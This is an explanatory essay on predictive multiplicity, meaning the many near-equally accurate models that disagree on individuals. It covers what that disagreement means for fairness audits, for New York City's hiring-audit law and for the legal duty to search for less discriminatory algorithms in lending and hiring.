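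Ambiguity can be much higher than 2e, because each additional model can make its mistakes on different people. Marx and colleagues construct a dataset of 100 cases on which four linear classifiers tie for the highest accuracy, each wrong about a different 25 cases. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, which is the 2e limit, but across all four there is disagreement on every case. Even a very accurate model class can have high ambiguity if the set of models is large enough.

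Cooper and colleagues note that predictions can be perfectly self-consistent and still inaccurate. If every near-optimal model wrongly rejects the same applicant, for example, her conflict ratio is 0 and her self-consistency is 1. These measures identify people whose result depends on the choice of model, so an auditor needs other methods to find people for whom every model is wrong.

### What researchers have measured

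The first measurements came from COMPAS. Marx and colleagues examined linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best and found an ambiguity of 44 per cent, the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of them. They also measured discrepancy, finding that replacing the best classifier with just one of the others could change the predictions for 17 per cent of people.

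A few unusual models can produce high ambiguity, but on COMPAS, ordinarily trained models also disagree often. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, which each combine the predictions of many decision trees, on different resamples of the training data. About half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 forests made a different prediction from the majority. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so the forests were almost evenly split. On Adult, a benchmark for predicting income from American census data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, which means that at most five forests differed from the majority.

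In a larger and more recent test, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of medical image: blood cells, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They used several network designs and trained 50 networks for each combination of design and dataset. Each network started with weights pretrained on ordinary photographs, except for a new final layer with random weights. Only those random starting weights differed among the 50 networks.

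At least one of the 50 networks disagreed with the others on anywhere from 1.2 per cent of test images, for blood cells, to 50 per cent, for breast ultrasounds. Each of these extremes comes from a single network design. The table shows how often two randomly drawn networks disagreed when both used ResNet50, a common design. Its last column gives the theoretical limit, which also holds for tasks with more than two possible answers, since two networks that give different answers cannot both be right.

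| Images | Number in test set | Average error | Two networks disagree | Limit (twice the error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Abdominal CT | 8,825 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Retinal scans | 1,000 | 11.7% | 5.4% | 23.4% |
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 16.1% | 10.0% | 32.2% |

In every row, two networks disagreed less often than one network erred. Lockfisch and colleagues cite an earlier result that the two rates should be about equal if the networks' combined probabilities match observed frequencies. Disagreement was lower here, and far below the limit, because the networks made many of the same mistakes. Breast ultrasound has only two possible answers, so the formula for d implies that two networks were both wrong on about 16.1 − 10.0/2 = 11 per cent of the images. The pattern is stronger in the chest X-rays. The most accurate ResNet50 had an error of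 16.8 per cent, but two ResNet50 networks disagreed only 3.3 per cent of the time, so a hospital that looked only for disagreement would miss most of the errors on those X-rays.

These rates probably understate the disagreement among all near-optimal networks, because the researchers varied the random seed but not the training data. Even so, the networks disagreed on half of the ultrasound images, so a patient's result on those images depended on the random seed.

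The 50 networks in each group may not all have been equally good. Lockfisch and colleagues counted a network as level with the best one if the confidence intervals for their error rates overlapped. The ultrasound test set had only 156 images, so those intervals were very wide, and a ResNet50 that erred on 21 per cent of the images counted as no worse than one that erred on 9.6 per cent. On a stricter test, which compares two networks image by image, only 41 per cent of the other ultrasound ResNet50 networks were level with the best. For ConvNeXt, another design, only 12 per cent were level with the best on abdominal CT. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from networks that really are worse. However, the best of 50 networks owes part of its lead to luck on the test images, and networks that did well on the validation images often did poorly on the test images, so the hospital could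 not have known in advance which one to pick.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas claim that more flexible models can bring more multiplicity along with more accuracy. In the same experiment, Lockfisch and colleagues compared a network design with 5.3 million adjustable parameters to a related one with 19.5 million. On retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger design was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, accuracy and agreement hardly changed. Greater flexibility therefore did not increase disagreement here. But even the smaller networks had far more parameters than training images, so the result may not hold for a lender that moves from a simple scorecard to a neural network. The averages also hide changes for individual patients, since 31 per cent of the ultrasound images changed from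 contested to uncontested or the reverse with the larger design.

### Does disagreement reach the decision?

Lockfisch and colleagues did not examine whether the conflicting predictions would have changed any patient's treatment. A doctor might ignore the score, or notice that it does not fit the other evidence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports the best test of this question so far, a field experiment in admissions at a highly selective American university.

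The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores, and applications were rising. To help its admissions officers decide which files to read early or look at again, it gave them a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, showing which tenth of the applicants a model placed that person in by predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two such models with the same features and method (boosted decision trees). They trained one on applicants from the 2020–21 admissions cycle and the other on those from that cycle and the one before. On held-out applicants, the models ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 86.9 and 87.8 per cent of the time.

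The two models gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. For about one applicant in five, the scores differed by three points or more. These rates should not be compared with the ambiguity figures above, because models have many more ways to differ on a ten-point scale than on a yes-or-no prediction. Disagreement was most common in the middle of the scale and rarest at the ends.

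For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which of the two models' scores to show the officers, without telling them which model it came from. Deliberately showing an unfairly low score would have been unethical, but neither model was clearly better, so no applicant received a score that the researchers knew to be worse. If the scores swayed the officers, applicants whose higher score was shown should have got in more often. The table covers the applicants whose two scores differed.

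| Applicants | Number | Admission rate, lower score shown | Admission rate, higher score shown | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.29 (0.48) |
| Second model gave the higher score | 7,139 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| Both groups together | 14,305 | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0.42 (0.33) |

A difference of 0.42 points with a standard error of 0.33 could easily be due to chance. The difference did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores, as one would expect if officers relied on them. When the first model's score was three points higher, showing that score went with a lower admission rate, and at most other gaps the choice of score had no detectable effect. Among the 3,561 applicants with differing scores who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, and who had a better chance of admission, showing the higher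 score went with an admission rate about half a point lower on average. The researchers detected no effect in any demographic group either.

The result is weaker than it first appears because the university admitted so few people. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that they can rule out effects larger than roughly one point. But only 4 per cent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so one extra point would raise an applicant's chance by a quarter, to 5 per cent. The experiment rules out a large effect on the class as a whole, but it was too small to detect an effect that a rejected applicant could reasonably care about.

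It also leaves open why the scores had so little influence. The officers may have paid them almost no attention, or they may have used them but treated small differences as noise. Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often, but this does not show that the officers used the scores, because they also read the grades and essays from which the models had computed them. The reason matters because, if the officers ignored the scores, the finding is weak evidence about workplaces where staff rely on them.

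Several conditions in this setting probably reduced the effect. The officers were experienced and could use their own judgement. They read essays, recommendation letters and background information, some of which the models lacked. The university presented the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off. The researchers did not vary any of these conditions, so they cannot say which mattered. They also compared only two models, whose disagreements partly reflect differences between one year's applicants and the next. Models of different types, or with different features, might disagree in ways that officers would respond to.

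This protection does not exist when software makes the decision. Suppose the university had automatically rejected everyone with a score below 6. An applicant with a 5 from one model and a 7 from the other would then have been rejected or kept in consideration depending only on which model the university used. Every disagreement that crosses the cut-off changes the outcome, because no officer can correct for it. Lenders that approve or refuse loans automatically face the same problem, as do employers whose software filters applications before anyone reads them.

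Many systems lie between these extremes: a person makes the final decision but is expected to give the score some weight. Evidence from such settings is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac, in which higher risk scores led judges to impose longer sentences and lower scores led to shorter ones. It also cites a randomised trial in which a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions. Both studies examined the effect of giving judges scores at all, whereas the admissions experiment compared two equally defensible scores for the same person. But if judges respond to the score they see, their sentences will probably also depend on which of several equally good models produced it.

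Du, Ngo and Wu showed that two models can agree on nearly every individual prediction and still lead decision-makers to take substantially different actions. Suppose a clinic treats patients whose risk of a disease is above 20 per cent. If two models put a patient's risk at 19 and 21 per cent, both predict that she is healthy, so a count of conflicting predictions would not include her, but only the second model would get her treated. An auditor therefore needs to know the deployer's cut-offs and how much freedom its staff have to depart from the score before judging how serious a given level of disagreement is.

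## What does an audit of the set show that an audit of one model does not?

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor examines one tool and reports its impact ratios, which the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

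impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the department's example, a résumé-screening tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 per cent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

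The law sets no minimum ratio. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Many of the ratios were unreliable, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Some auditors tested tools on invented applicants, in at least one case with scores from a random-number generator.

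This is partly a failure of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective". In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients that it now expects the department to become more aggressive in general.

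Better enforcement would improve the data, but the audit would still describe a single model. A ratio of 0.84 does not show whether an equally accurate screening tool would have reached 0.95, or whether the vendor would get 0.84 again after retraining. The required calculations do not include accuracy, so an auditor cannot use them to identify equally accurate alternatives.

### Could an equally accurate model have a smaller gap?

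Suppose a lender has records of 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups. It sorts them by length of credit history and by whether they have missed payments.

| Category | Group A | Group B | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, no missed payments | 40 | 25 | 60 | 5 |
| Long history, missed payments | 30 | 15 | 24 | 21 |
| Short history, no missed payments | 10 | 35 | 22 | 23 |
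| Short history, missed payments | 20 | 25 | 5 | 40 |

A model in this small class approves or rejects everyone in a category, so there are 16 possible models. Twelve of them err on at least 44 per cent of borrowers. The other four do much better:

| Whom the model approves | Error | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history (the deployed model) | 26.5% | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
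| All but short history with missed payments | 27.0% | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Long history with no missed payments | 28.0% | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| No missed payments | 28.5% | 50% | 60% | −10 points |

An audit of the deployed model alone finds a gap of 30 points and an impact ratio of 0.57. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the set also contains the second model, which makes one more mistake in 200 and has a gap of 5 points. An audit of the set therefore shows that most of the gap was avoidable at almost the same accuracy.

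That conclusion depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The second model approves 45 more people, 23 of whom default. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would not regard the two models as equally good, so an auditor would have to use a loss function that reflects those costs.

For larger classes, nobody can check every model by hand. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, give an algorithm for finding the two ends of the range. To find the smallest gap, it searches for a model that minimises

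gap + λ × (error − highest error allowed)

where λ (lambda) is the price of an extra point of error. The algorithm trains a model for one value of λ. If the model's error is above the limit, it raises λ and trains again, and if there is room to spare, it lowers λ. Each round only changes how much weight the training gives to each case, so the method works with many kinds of model. To find the largest gap, the auditor runs the same procedure with the sign of the gap reversed.

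The algorithm can return a random mix of two models instead of a single model. In the lending example, with an error limit of 27.5 per cent, it would settle at λ = 10, where the second and fourth models tie. Using the second model for a random two-thirds of applicants and the fourth for the rest gives an error of exactly 27.5 per cent and a gap of zero on average. No single model within the limit has so small a gap. Since many lenders would not want to assign applicants to models at random, an auditor should also report the best single model.

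Coston and colleagues measure the tolerance from the deployed model's loss, whereas the usual definition measures it from the best model's. This suits an audit because the firm would be replacing the deployed model. It also means that searching a wider class of models can widen the range but not narrow it. A fairer model found in a narrow class therefore remains a valid finding, but an auditor who finds none might still find one in a wider class.

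The researchers tried the method on COMPAS, the name of both a commercial risk score that draws on up to 137 features and the dataset that journalists assembled to examine it. They searched only logistic regressions on a defendant's age and number of prior offences, and allowed a loss up to 1 per cent above that of the COMPAS score. The table shows how much higher the average score was for Black than for white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1.

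| Defendants compared | Smallest gap in the set | Largest gap in the set | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any model in the set on all three measures. This is possible because COMPAS need not belong to the two-variable class of models. Coston and colleagues conclude that its disparities are unjustified, in the sense that competing models would reduce them without hurting performance. However, even the fairest model gave Black defendants higher scores among people who did not reoffend. It is unknown whether a model with more features could close that gap. The data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, and the analysis assumes that time in jail did not affect reoffending.

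Missing outcomes are a wider problem. A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and an employer never sees how rejected candidates would have done the job. Coston and colleagues estimate each rejected loan applicant's risk from approved applicants with similar records. This requires that the lender's past decisions depended only on recorded features, and that applicants of every kind had some chance of a loan. They tested this with 7,414 loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which the bank had funded 44.9 per cent. To have outcomes for everyone, they simulated both the funding decisions and the defaults. Measuring only the funded applicants understated the disparities of every method they compared.

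### Would the result survive retraining?

An audit result depends partly on who happened to apply. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor can account for this chance variation with a confidence interval, which can be calculated from one model.

The result also depends on the training run, which an audit of one model cannot show. The auditor has to retrain the model many times and measure the gap each time on the same test applicants. Ganesh (2024), in *Model Multiplicity for Responsible AI*, summarises experiments in which the order of the training data had a dominant effect on how a model treated different groups. The last few updates mattered so much that the researchers could make a model more or less fair by choosing the order. A firm could therefore pass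 a single-model audit by luck, or by submitting whichever training run passed.

Researchers' conclusions about fairness have the same weakness. Cooper and colleagues, who trained 101 random forests on resampled COMPAS data, also built a combined model that abstains when too many of its members disagree. They reported that once they took arbitrariness into account, most standard benchmarks for fair classification were close to fair without any fairness method. Ganesh cites earlier studies in which the apparent success of methods for reducing bias depended on factors such as the random seed. A researcher who compares a "fair" model with an ordinary one after a single run of each may therefore mistake luck for an improvement.

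Abstention can reduce the measured gap by leaving out the people about whom the models disagree, but someone still has to decide about those people. If a group has more contested cases, its members will wait for that decision more often.

Suppose the deployed model has a gap of six points, while 50 retrained versions have gaps between −2 and 7 points, with an average of 2. The firm could then probably find a fairer version by retraining, without changing its data or features. The variation does not excuse the firm, because its applicants experienced the six-point gap. If all 50 gaps were instead between 5 and 7 points, the cause would more likely lie in the data, the features or the choice of target, and more retraining would not help much.

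An audit of the set can also show that the same training process often produces models with large gaps. In that case, finding no gap in the deployed model gives little assurance about next year's version. The firm can't solve this by keeping the version that looks fairest on the audit data, because, as Ganesh warns, models selected this way may not behave as well in new settings. The auditor should test the chosen version on applicants whose data was not used to choose it.

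### Does one group bear more of the arbitrariness?

Two hiring models can both have an impact ratio of 1.00 even when the choice between them affects more people in one group than in another. Suppose 100 majority and 100 minority candidates apply, and two equally accurate models each recommend 40 from each group. The models recommend the same 40 majority candidates, but only 20 minority candidates appear on both lists. The choice of model then decides the result for 40 minority candidates and no majority candidates, yet an audit of either model alone under Local Law 144 would find equal selection rates for the two groups.

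Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, looked for this pattern in survey data on 2,779 applications to Canadian companies. They trained small neural networks with different features, settings and random seeds, and kept sets of 20 that performed similarly. Self-consistency, the chance that two randomly drawn models agree about a person, was noticeably lower for applicants perceived as women. Overall, predictions varied more when the models had to be similar in fairness as well as accuracy.

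The paper argues that unequal arbitrariness can count as discrimination under Canadian law. Courts there apply the *Moore* test, from a 2012 Supreme Court case. The person complaining must show that they have a protected characteristic, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in it.

The second requirement, adverse impact, is the difficult one. In a hypothetical case from Ganesh and colleagues, an employer in Ontario chooses between two models that recommend minority candidates at a fair rate but recommend different ones. A minority candidate is no less likely to be recommended than anyone else, so it is unclear what the adverse impact is. The researchers answer that the burden is unpredictability. They rely on *Andrews*, a 1989 case that defined discrimination to include burdens that fall on one group and not on others. Minority candidates would find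 it harder to judge which jobs to apply for, so they would have to apply for more. They would also find it harder to improve their chances. A rejected candidate might learn that more experience would help, gain it, and then find that an updated model favours a further degree.

If a court accepted all this, the candidate would have only a *prima facie* case. The employer could still try to justify the disparity under another Supreme Court test, *Meiorin*.

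The argument about unpredictability is more convincing when the employer retrains often, because with one fixed model, candidates face the same rule every time they apply and never encounter the alternative models. The third requirement needs better evidence than the experiment provides. The hypothetical candidate belongs to an ethnic minority, but the experiment compared perceived genders in a single hiring dataset. A real complainant would need measurements for the relevant group from the employer's own system. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no real cases to draw on.

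Even so, auditors can use the comparison to find a problem that they could not detect from impact ratios. If predictions for one group are less consistent because the training data contain few of its members, the firm may be able to make them more consistent by collecting more data about that group.

### Does the task need this feature, or only this model?

An auditor may worry that a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race. Testing the deployed model can show that it uses postcode, but not whether a model must use postcode to be accurate. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici address this question with model class reliance, which measures how much the near-optimal models in a class depend on a variable.

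For one model, reliance is the loss after scrambling the variable divided by the loss before. A value of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, while 1.2 means that it raises the loss by 20 per cent. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the set:

MCR− = lowest reliance of any model in the set

MCR+ = highest reliance of any model in the set

Parikh describes a variable with a narrow range as robustly important, but the range must also lie well above 1. If MCR− for postcode is 1.0 and MCR+ is 1.3, some near-optimal models depend heavily on postcode but at least one does not use it, so the lender cannot say that accuracy requires it. If MCR− were 1.2, every near-optimal model in the class would depend considerably on postcode. If MCR+ were 1.0, none would depend on it, and an auditor could rule out reliance on postcode without examining the deployed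 model, as long as that model belonged to the set.

The FICO credit models that Rudin and colleagues trained already imply wide ranges of reliance on two variables. Reliance on the share of revolving credit in use runs from 1.00 to at least 1.23, and reliance on the external risk estimate runs from 1.01 or less to at least 1.18. Neither variable seems indispensable, although both matter a great deal to one of the models.

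Correlated variables complicate the result. Parikh gives the example of two predictors with a correlation of about 0.99. One accurate model can rely mainly on the first and another mainly on the second, so the lowest reliance on each is close to 1, even if every accurate model needs at least one of them. An auditor who suspects this should scramble the two together. Similarly, a lender may drop postcode and keep most of the disparity, because other variables in the new model carry much the same information. Model class reliance therefore cannot replace a measurement of the disparity.

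The range also depends on the sample of data. To account for this, Donnelly and colleagues introduced the Rashomon Importance Distribution in 2023, which combines a variable's importance across near-optimal models and across possible samples. An auditor can then see how often a variable is important as well as how important it can be. In 2025 they extended this work to unrecorded variables. A missed payment, for example, might predict default mainly because it reflects an illness the lender does not know about. Their bounds on a variable's importance account for such omissions, the limited sample and the choice among near-optimal models.

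### What the auditor needs

These audits need much more access than Local Law 144 provides. The table compares the minimum requirements.

| Audit | Data | Models and code | Choices to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio of one tool | Selections or scores, and group membership | None | Groups to compare |
| Range of gaps at similar accuracy | Features, outcomes and group membership, with estimates for rejected applicants | A way to train models with weighted cases, and the deployed model's average loss and gap | Loss function, tolerance, model class and measure of disparity |
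| Stability under retraining | The same, plus fresh test data | The firm's full training code, including its random settings | Number of runs and what to vary |
| Arbitrariness by group | Features, outcomes and group membership | A varied candidate pool | Tolerance, pool size and measure of agreement |
| Reliance on a feature | Features and outcomes | A method for finding the lowest and highest reliance in the set | Tolerance, model class and variables to scramble together |

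The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* notes that few organisations give independent researchers access, so auditors often use public data or try to reproduce the system themselves. It contrasts this with finance, where regulated auditors have a legal right to information. The COMPAS audit by Coston and colleagues shows that public data can be enough to find an avoidable gap. Coston and colleagues could not test how the vendor's own training process behaves without the vendor's code.

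The amount of computing required is another obstacle. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a recruitment company whose models assess written answers and video interviews. They consider it impractical to train enough of these models to measure the arbitrariness properly.

### Objections

If the audited firm supplies the candidate models, it can influence the result. Gerchick and colleagues describe a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that give the most flattering figures. A firm could similarly leave out fairer models, so that the gap in its chosen model looks unavoidable, or add models with larger gaps, so that the gap in its chosen model looks moderate.

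When the firm chooses the pool of models, the pool can still provide evidence against the firm, but it does little to support the firm's claim that it had no better option. If the pool contains an equally accurate model with a much smaller gap, the gap was avoidable, no matter who trained that model. If it contains none, the auditor has learned little and should search independently or ask the firm to register its search in advance. New York's rule bars auditors who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but that would not help an auditor who has to accept the firm's choice of models.

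An average gap across the set includes undeployed models, which harm nobody, so an audit should always report the deployed model's own figures first. The other models matter as evidence about the firm's choice. Black and colleagues warn that selecting on accuracy alone could hide intentional discrimination. A developer who wants to exclude a group could choose whichever of several equally accurate models excludes that group, then defend the choice by citing its accuracy. An auditor who sees only that model would have trouble detecting this.

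The last difficulty is that the result depends on the tolerance. In the lending example, the gap for single models is 30 points at a tolerance of zero, between 5 and 30 at one percentage point, and between −10 and 30 at two. An auditor who wanted to embarrass the lender could choose a loose tolerance, and the lender could insist on a strict one. Publishing the range at every tolerance would let readers see how much accuracy the lender would have to give up for each reduction in the gap.

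The size of the test sample also limits how strict a tolerance can usefully be. With 200 borrowers, an error rate of 27 per cent has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the test cannot reliably rank the four models. If the lender tested them on 20,000 borrowers and found the same percentages, the third and fourth models would be clearly less accurate than the deployed one. The second model's extra half-point of error could still be due to chance, and its gap would still be 25 points smaller than the deployed model's.

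## Must a firm search the set for a less discriminatory model?

In the lending example, the deployed model approved the two groups at rates 30 percentage points apart. Another model made one more mistake in 200 but had a gap of only 5 points. If a rejected borrower sued under American law, the existence of that other model could decide the case. Lawyers call it a less discriminatory alternative, and computer scientists call it a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA) when the alternative is a model. Courts have never settled whether a firm must look for one before it deploys a model. In April 2026 the federal regulator of consumer credit denied that the main credit law covers unintended discrimination, and two lawsuits now challenge that position.

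### How a disparate impact case works

A firm can break American discrimination law without intending to. If a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and the firm cannot justify it, the practice has an unlawful disparate impact. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment case. It later spread to housing and credit. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe the usual three steps:

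1. The plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact, for example that a lender's model approves a smaller share of Black applicants than of white ones.
2. The firm shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the same need with less disparate impact.

A near-optimal model with a smaller gap is the kind of alternative the plaintiff needs. But a rejected applicant rarely has the lender's data, its training code or the money to train hundreds of models.

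Plaintiffs did not always bear the burden of finding an alternative. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that the employer had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve the business purpose equally well with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the complaining party's task, and most courts adopted that framework. But in 1978 four federal agencies issued guidelines that required an employer who validates a hiring test to also make a reasonable search for alternatives. When Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, it defined the alternative by reference to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, which was unclear. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) placed the burden on plaintiffs in 2013, reasoning that this "does not require either party to prove a negative".

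Courts and agencies also disagree about how effective the alternative must be. Some courts require it to be equally effective, while the federal employment agency has accepted "comparably effective" alternatives. HUD rejected the "equally effective" standard for housing. Some courts have rejected alternatives because they cost too much, but the court in *Lorillard* held that extra administrative expense does not excuse discrimination. American law has no fixed equivalent of the tolerance ε, so a plaintiff and a lender who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether an LDA exists.

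### The case for making the firm look

Lenders usually defend a model by arguing that it predicts default well and that good predictions require accepting the gap between groups. Black and colleagues argue that this defence works only if there is a single best model. If many models predict equally well but their gaps differ, a lender cannot call its own model "necessary" without checking the others. They would therefore make a reasonable search part of the firm's justification. Even if the firm had searched, a plaintiff could still win by producing a good alternative that the firm had missed.

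They also argue that developers can search for a less discriminatory model more easily than plaintiffs can. Developers already train and compare many candidates to find the most accurate one, so recording each candidate's disparity adds little work. They consider it practically trivial to add a disparity measure to an automated hyperparameter search. Plaintiffs would have to rebuild the whole process from outside the firm.

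The proposed duty has four parts. A firm would collect or infer the demographic data it needs and protect that data. It would measure disparities before deployment and regularly afterwards. It would search for LDAs and record why it stopped searching. It would also have a procedure for deciding when to adopt one. Black and colleagues would presume that a firm without these procedures had failed in its duty.

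How hard a firm must search would depend on the size of the disparity, the firm's resources and what its competitors do. At a minimum, the firm would be expected to take any step that pays for itself, such as collecting a new feature that raises accuracy enough to cover its cost. Some useful steps need no new data. In research on American tax audits, for example, models had less disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had cheated.

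The argument is strongest against a firm that never searched for a less discriminatory model. It is weaker as a prediction of what the firm would have found, since Black and colleagues accept that a search is not guaranteed to produce a large reduction in discrimination.

### A search at a real lender

Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model after others raised concerns about discrimination. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than non-Hispanic white applicants, by a margin that was statistically and practically significant. The monitor then looked for alternatives by trying different subsets of the model's input features and different hyperparameters.

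Upstart judged its models by how well they predicted default and early repayment, a measure with a margin of uncertainty. The monitor used that margin as its tolerance for deciding which alternatives were good enough. It reasoned that an alternative within the margin served Upstart's purposes about as well as the existing model, which Upstart had already accepted. Several models with smaller disparities passed this test.

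Upstart rejected the approach, saying that the alternative "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The two sides never agreed on how to compare performance, and the work ended in an impasse after most of two years. Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

The monitor showed that a limited search can find fairer candidates for a commercial lender. Black and colleagues think that Upstart would probably have found one faster and more cheaply by searching during development, and that seems likely. The main obstacle, though, was that Upstart refused to adopt one, so a duty to search would have achieved little without a rule about acceptable losses in accuracy. With few test cases, a model that really is worse can pass the monitor's own rule, just as it can pass the test of overlapping confidence intervals used for the ultrasound networks.

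### How much could a search gain?

If most near-optimal models had similar gaps between groups, searching for a fairer one would waste a firm's money. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* tests whether they do by comparing models drawn at random from the set with the fairest model in it.

The researchers used the largest set they could define. They ignored model classes and counted every possible way of assigning yes or no to the people in a dataset, as long as its expected accuracy was within ε of the best possible. They started from an estimate of each person's probability p of a positive outcome, such as repaying a loan. The best decision is to approve everyone with p above 0.5. Reversing the decision about one person raises the expected number of mistakes by

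|2p − 1|

Rejecting an applicant who has a 95 per cent chance of repaying adds 0.9 more expected mistakes than accepting her would, while rejecting one who has a 52 per cent chance adds only 0.04.

Reversing borderline decisions can therefore reduce a gap with little loss of accuracy. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups and will accept a loss of half a percentage point in accuracy, or five more expected mistakes. Reversing the decision on an applicant with a 48 or 52 per cent chance of repaying adds 0.04 expected mistakes, so the lender can reverse 125 decisions if there are enough such applicants. Each reversal moves one group's approval rate by 0.2 points, so 125 can close a gap of 25 points.

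To find the fairest assignment, the researchers ranked people by how much of the tolerance reversing their decisions would use. They reversed the decisions that would narrow the gap, starting with those that used the least, until the gap closed or the tolerance ran out. On German Credit, a benchmark with 1,000 people, and on a health dataset with 184,308, they eliminated the gap with a tolerance of less than half a percentage point. On the Adult income data, they needed slightly more than two points. Assignments drawn at random from the same sets were much less fair than the fairest one at every tolerance, so a developer who selects on accuracy alone is unlikely to end up near the fairest model by chance.

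Drawing many models and keeping the fairest gave mixed results. On German Credit, with a tolerance of two points, the fairest 2.5 per cent of random draws had a gap at least 46 per cent smaller than the most accurate model's. The researchers suggest that a firm could achieve this reduction by taking the fairest of 40 draws. But 40 independent draws have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.975⁴⁰) of including a model from the fairest 2.5 per cent, and a firm would need 119 draws for a 95 per cent chance. On the health data, random draws from the full set did little to reduce the gap, although draws from linear models did better.

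These figures are best read as an upper limit on what a firm could achieve. The fairest assignment need not follow any consistent rule, so training algorithms might be unable to produce it. It also uses group membership, rejecting borderline members of one group and approving borderline members of the other. A lender that did this openly would be treating applicants differently by race or sex, which the law separately forbids. The researchers note that lawyers disagree about how far a search may use protected characteristics.

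Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) searched a more realistic class of models, linear classifiers. They used an optimisation solver to look for less discriminatory classifiers on a fixed dataset, while limiting both the false positive and false negative rates (described in Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*). A limit on wrongly approved borrowers could exclude an alternative like the 5-point model in the lending example, which approved more people who defaulted.

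### Could a firm say that no fairer model exists?

If one group repays more often than another, a model has to approve that group more often only when its accuracy is above a threshold, which Laufer and colleagues calculate. Suppose each of two groups has 500 applicants, of whom 80 per cent would repay in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. A perfect model approves exactly those who would repay, which leaves a gap of 20 points in approval rates. To close it, the lender has to make 100 mistakes, by rejecting good borrowers from the first group, approving bad ones from the second, or both. The most accurate policy with equal approval rates is therefore 90 per cent accurate, and a firm whose model is less accurate than that cannot claim that the difference in repayment rates made the gap unavoidable.

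Their general formula allows the two kinds of mistake to have different costs. They define a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the weight on wrong approvals. An alternative with no gap and at least the same utility exists if the current model's utility is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' repayment rates, where BR₁ is the higher. In the example, with λ = 1, U* is 1 − (500/700) × 0.2, or about 0.86. A lender that approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 40 per cent of those who would not has a utility of 0.40, well below that limit.

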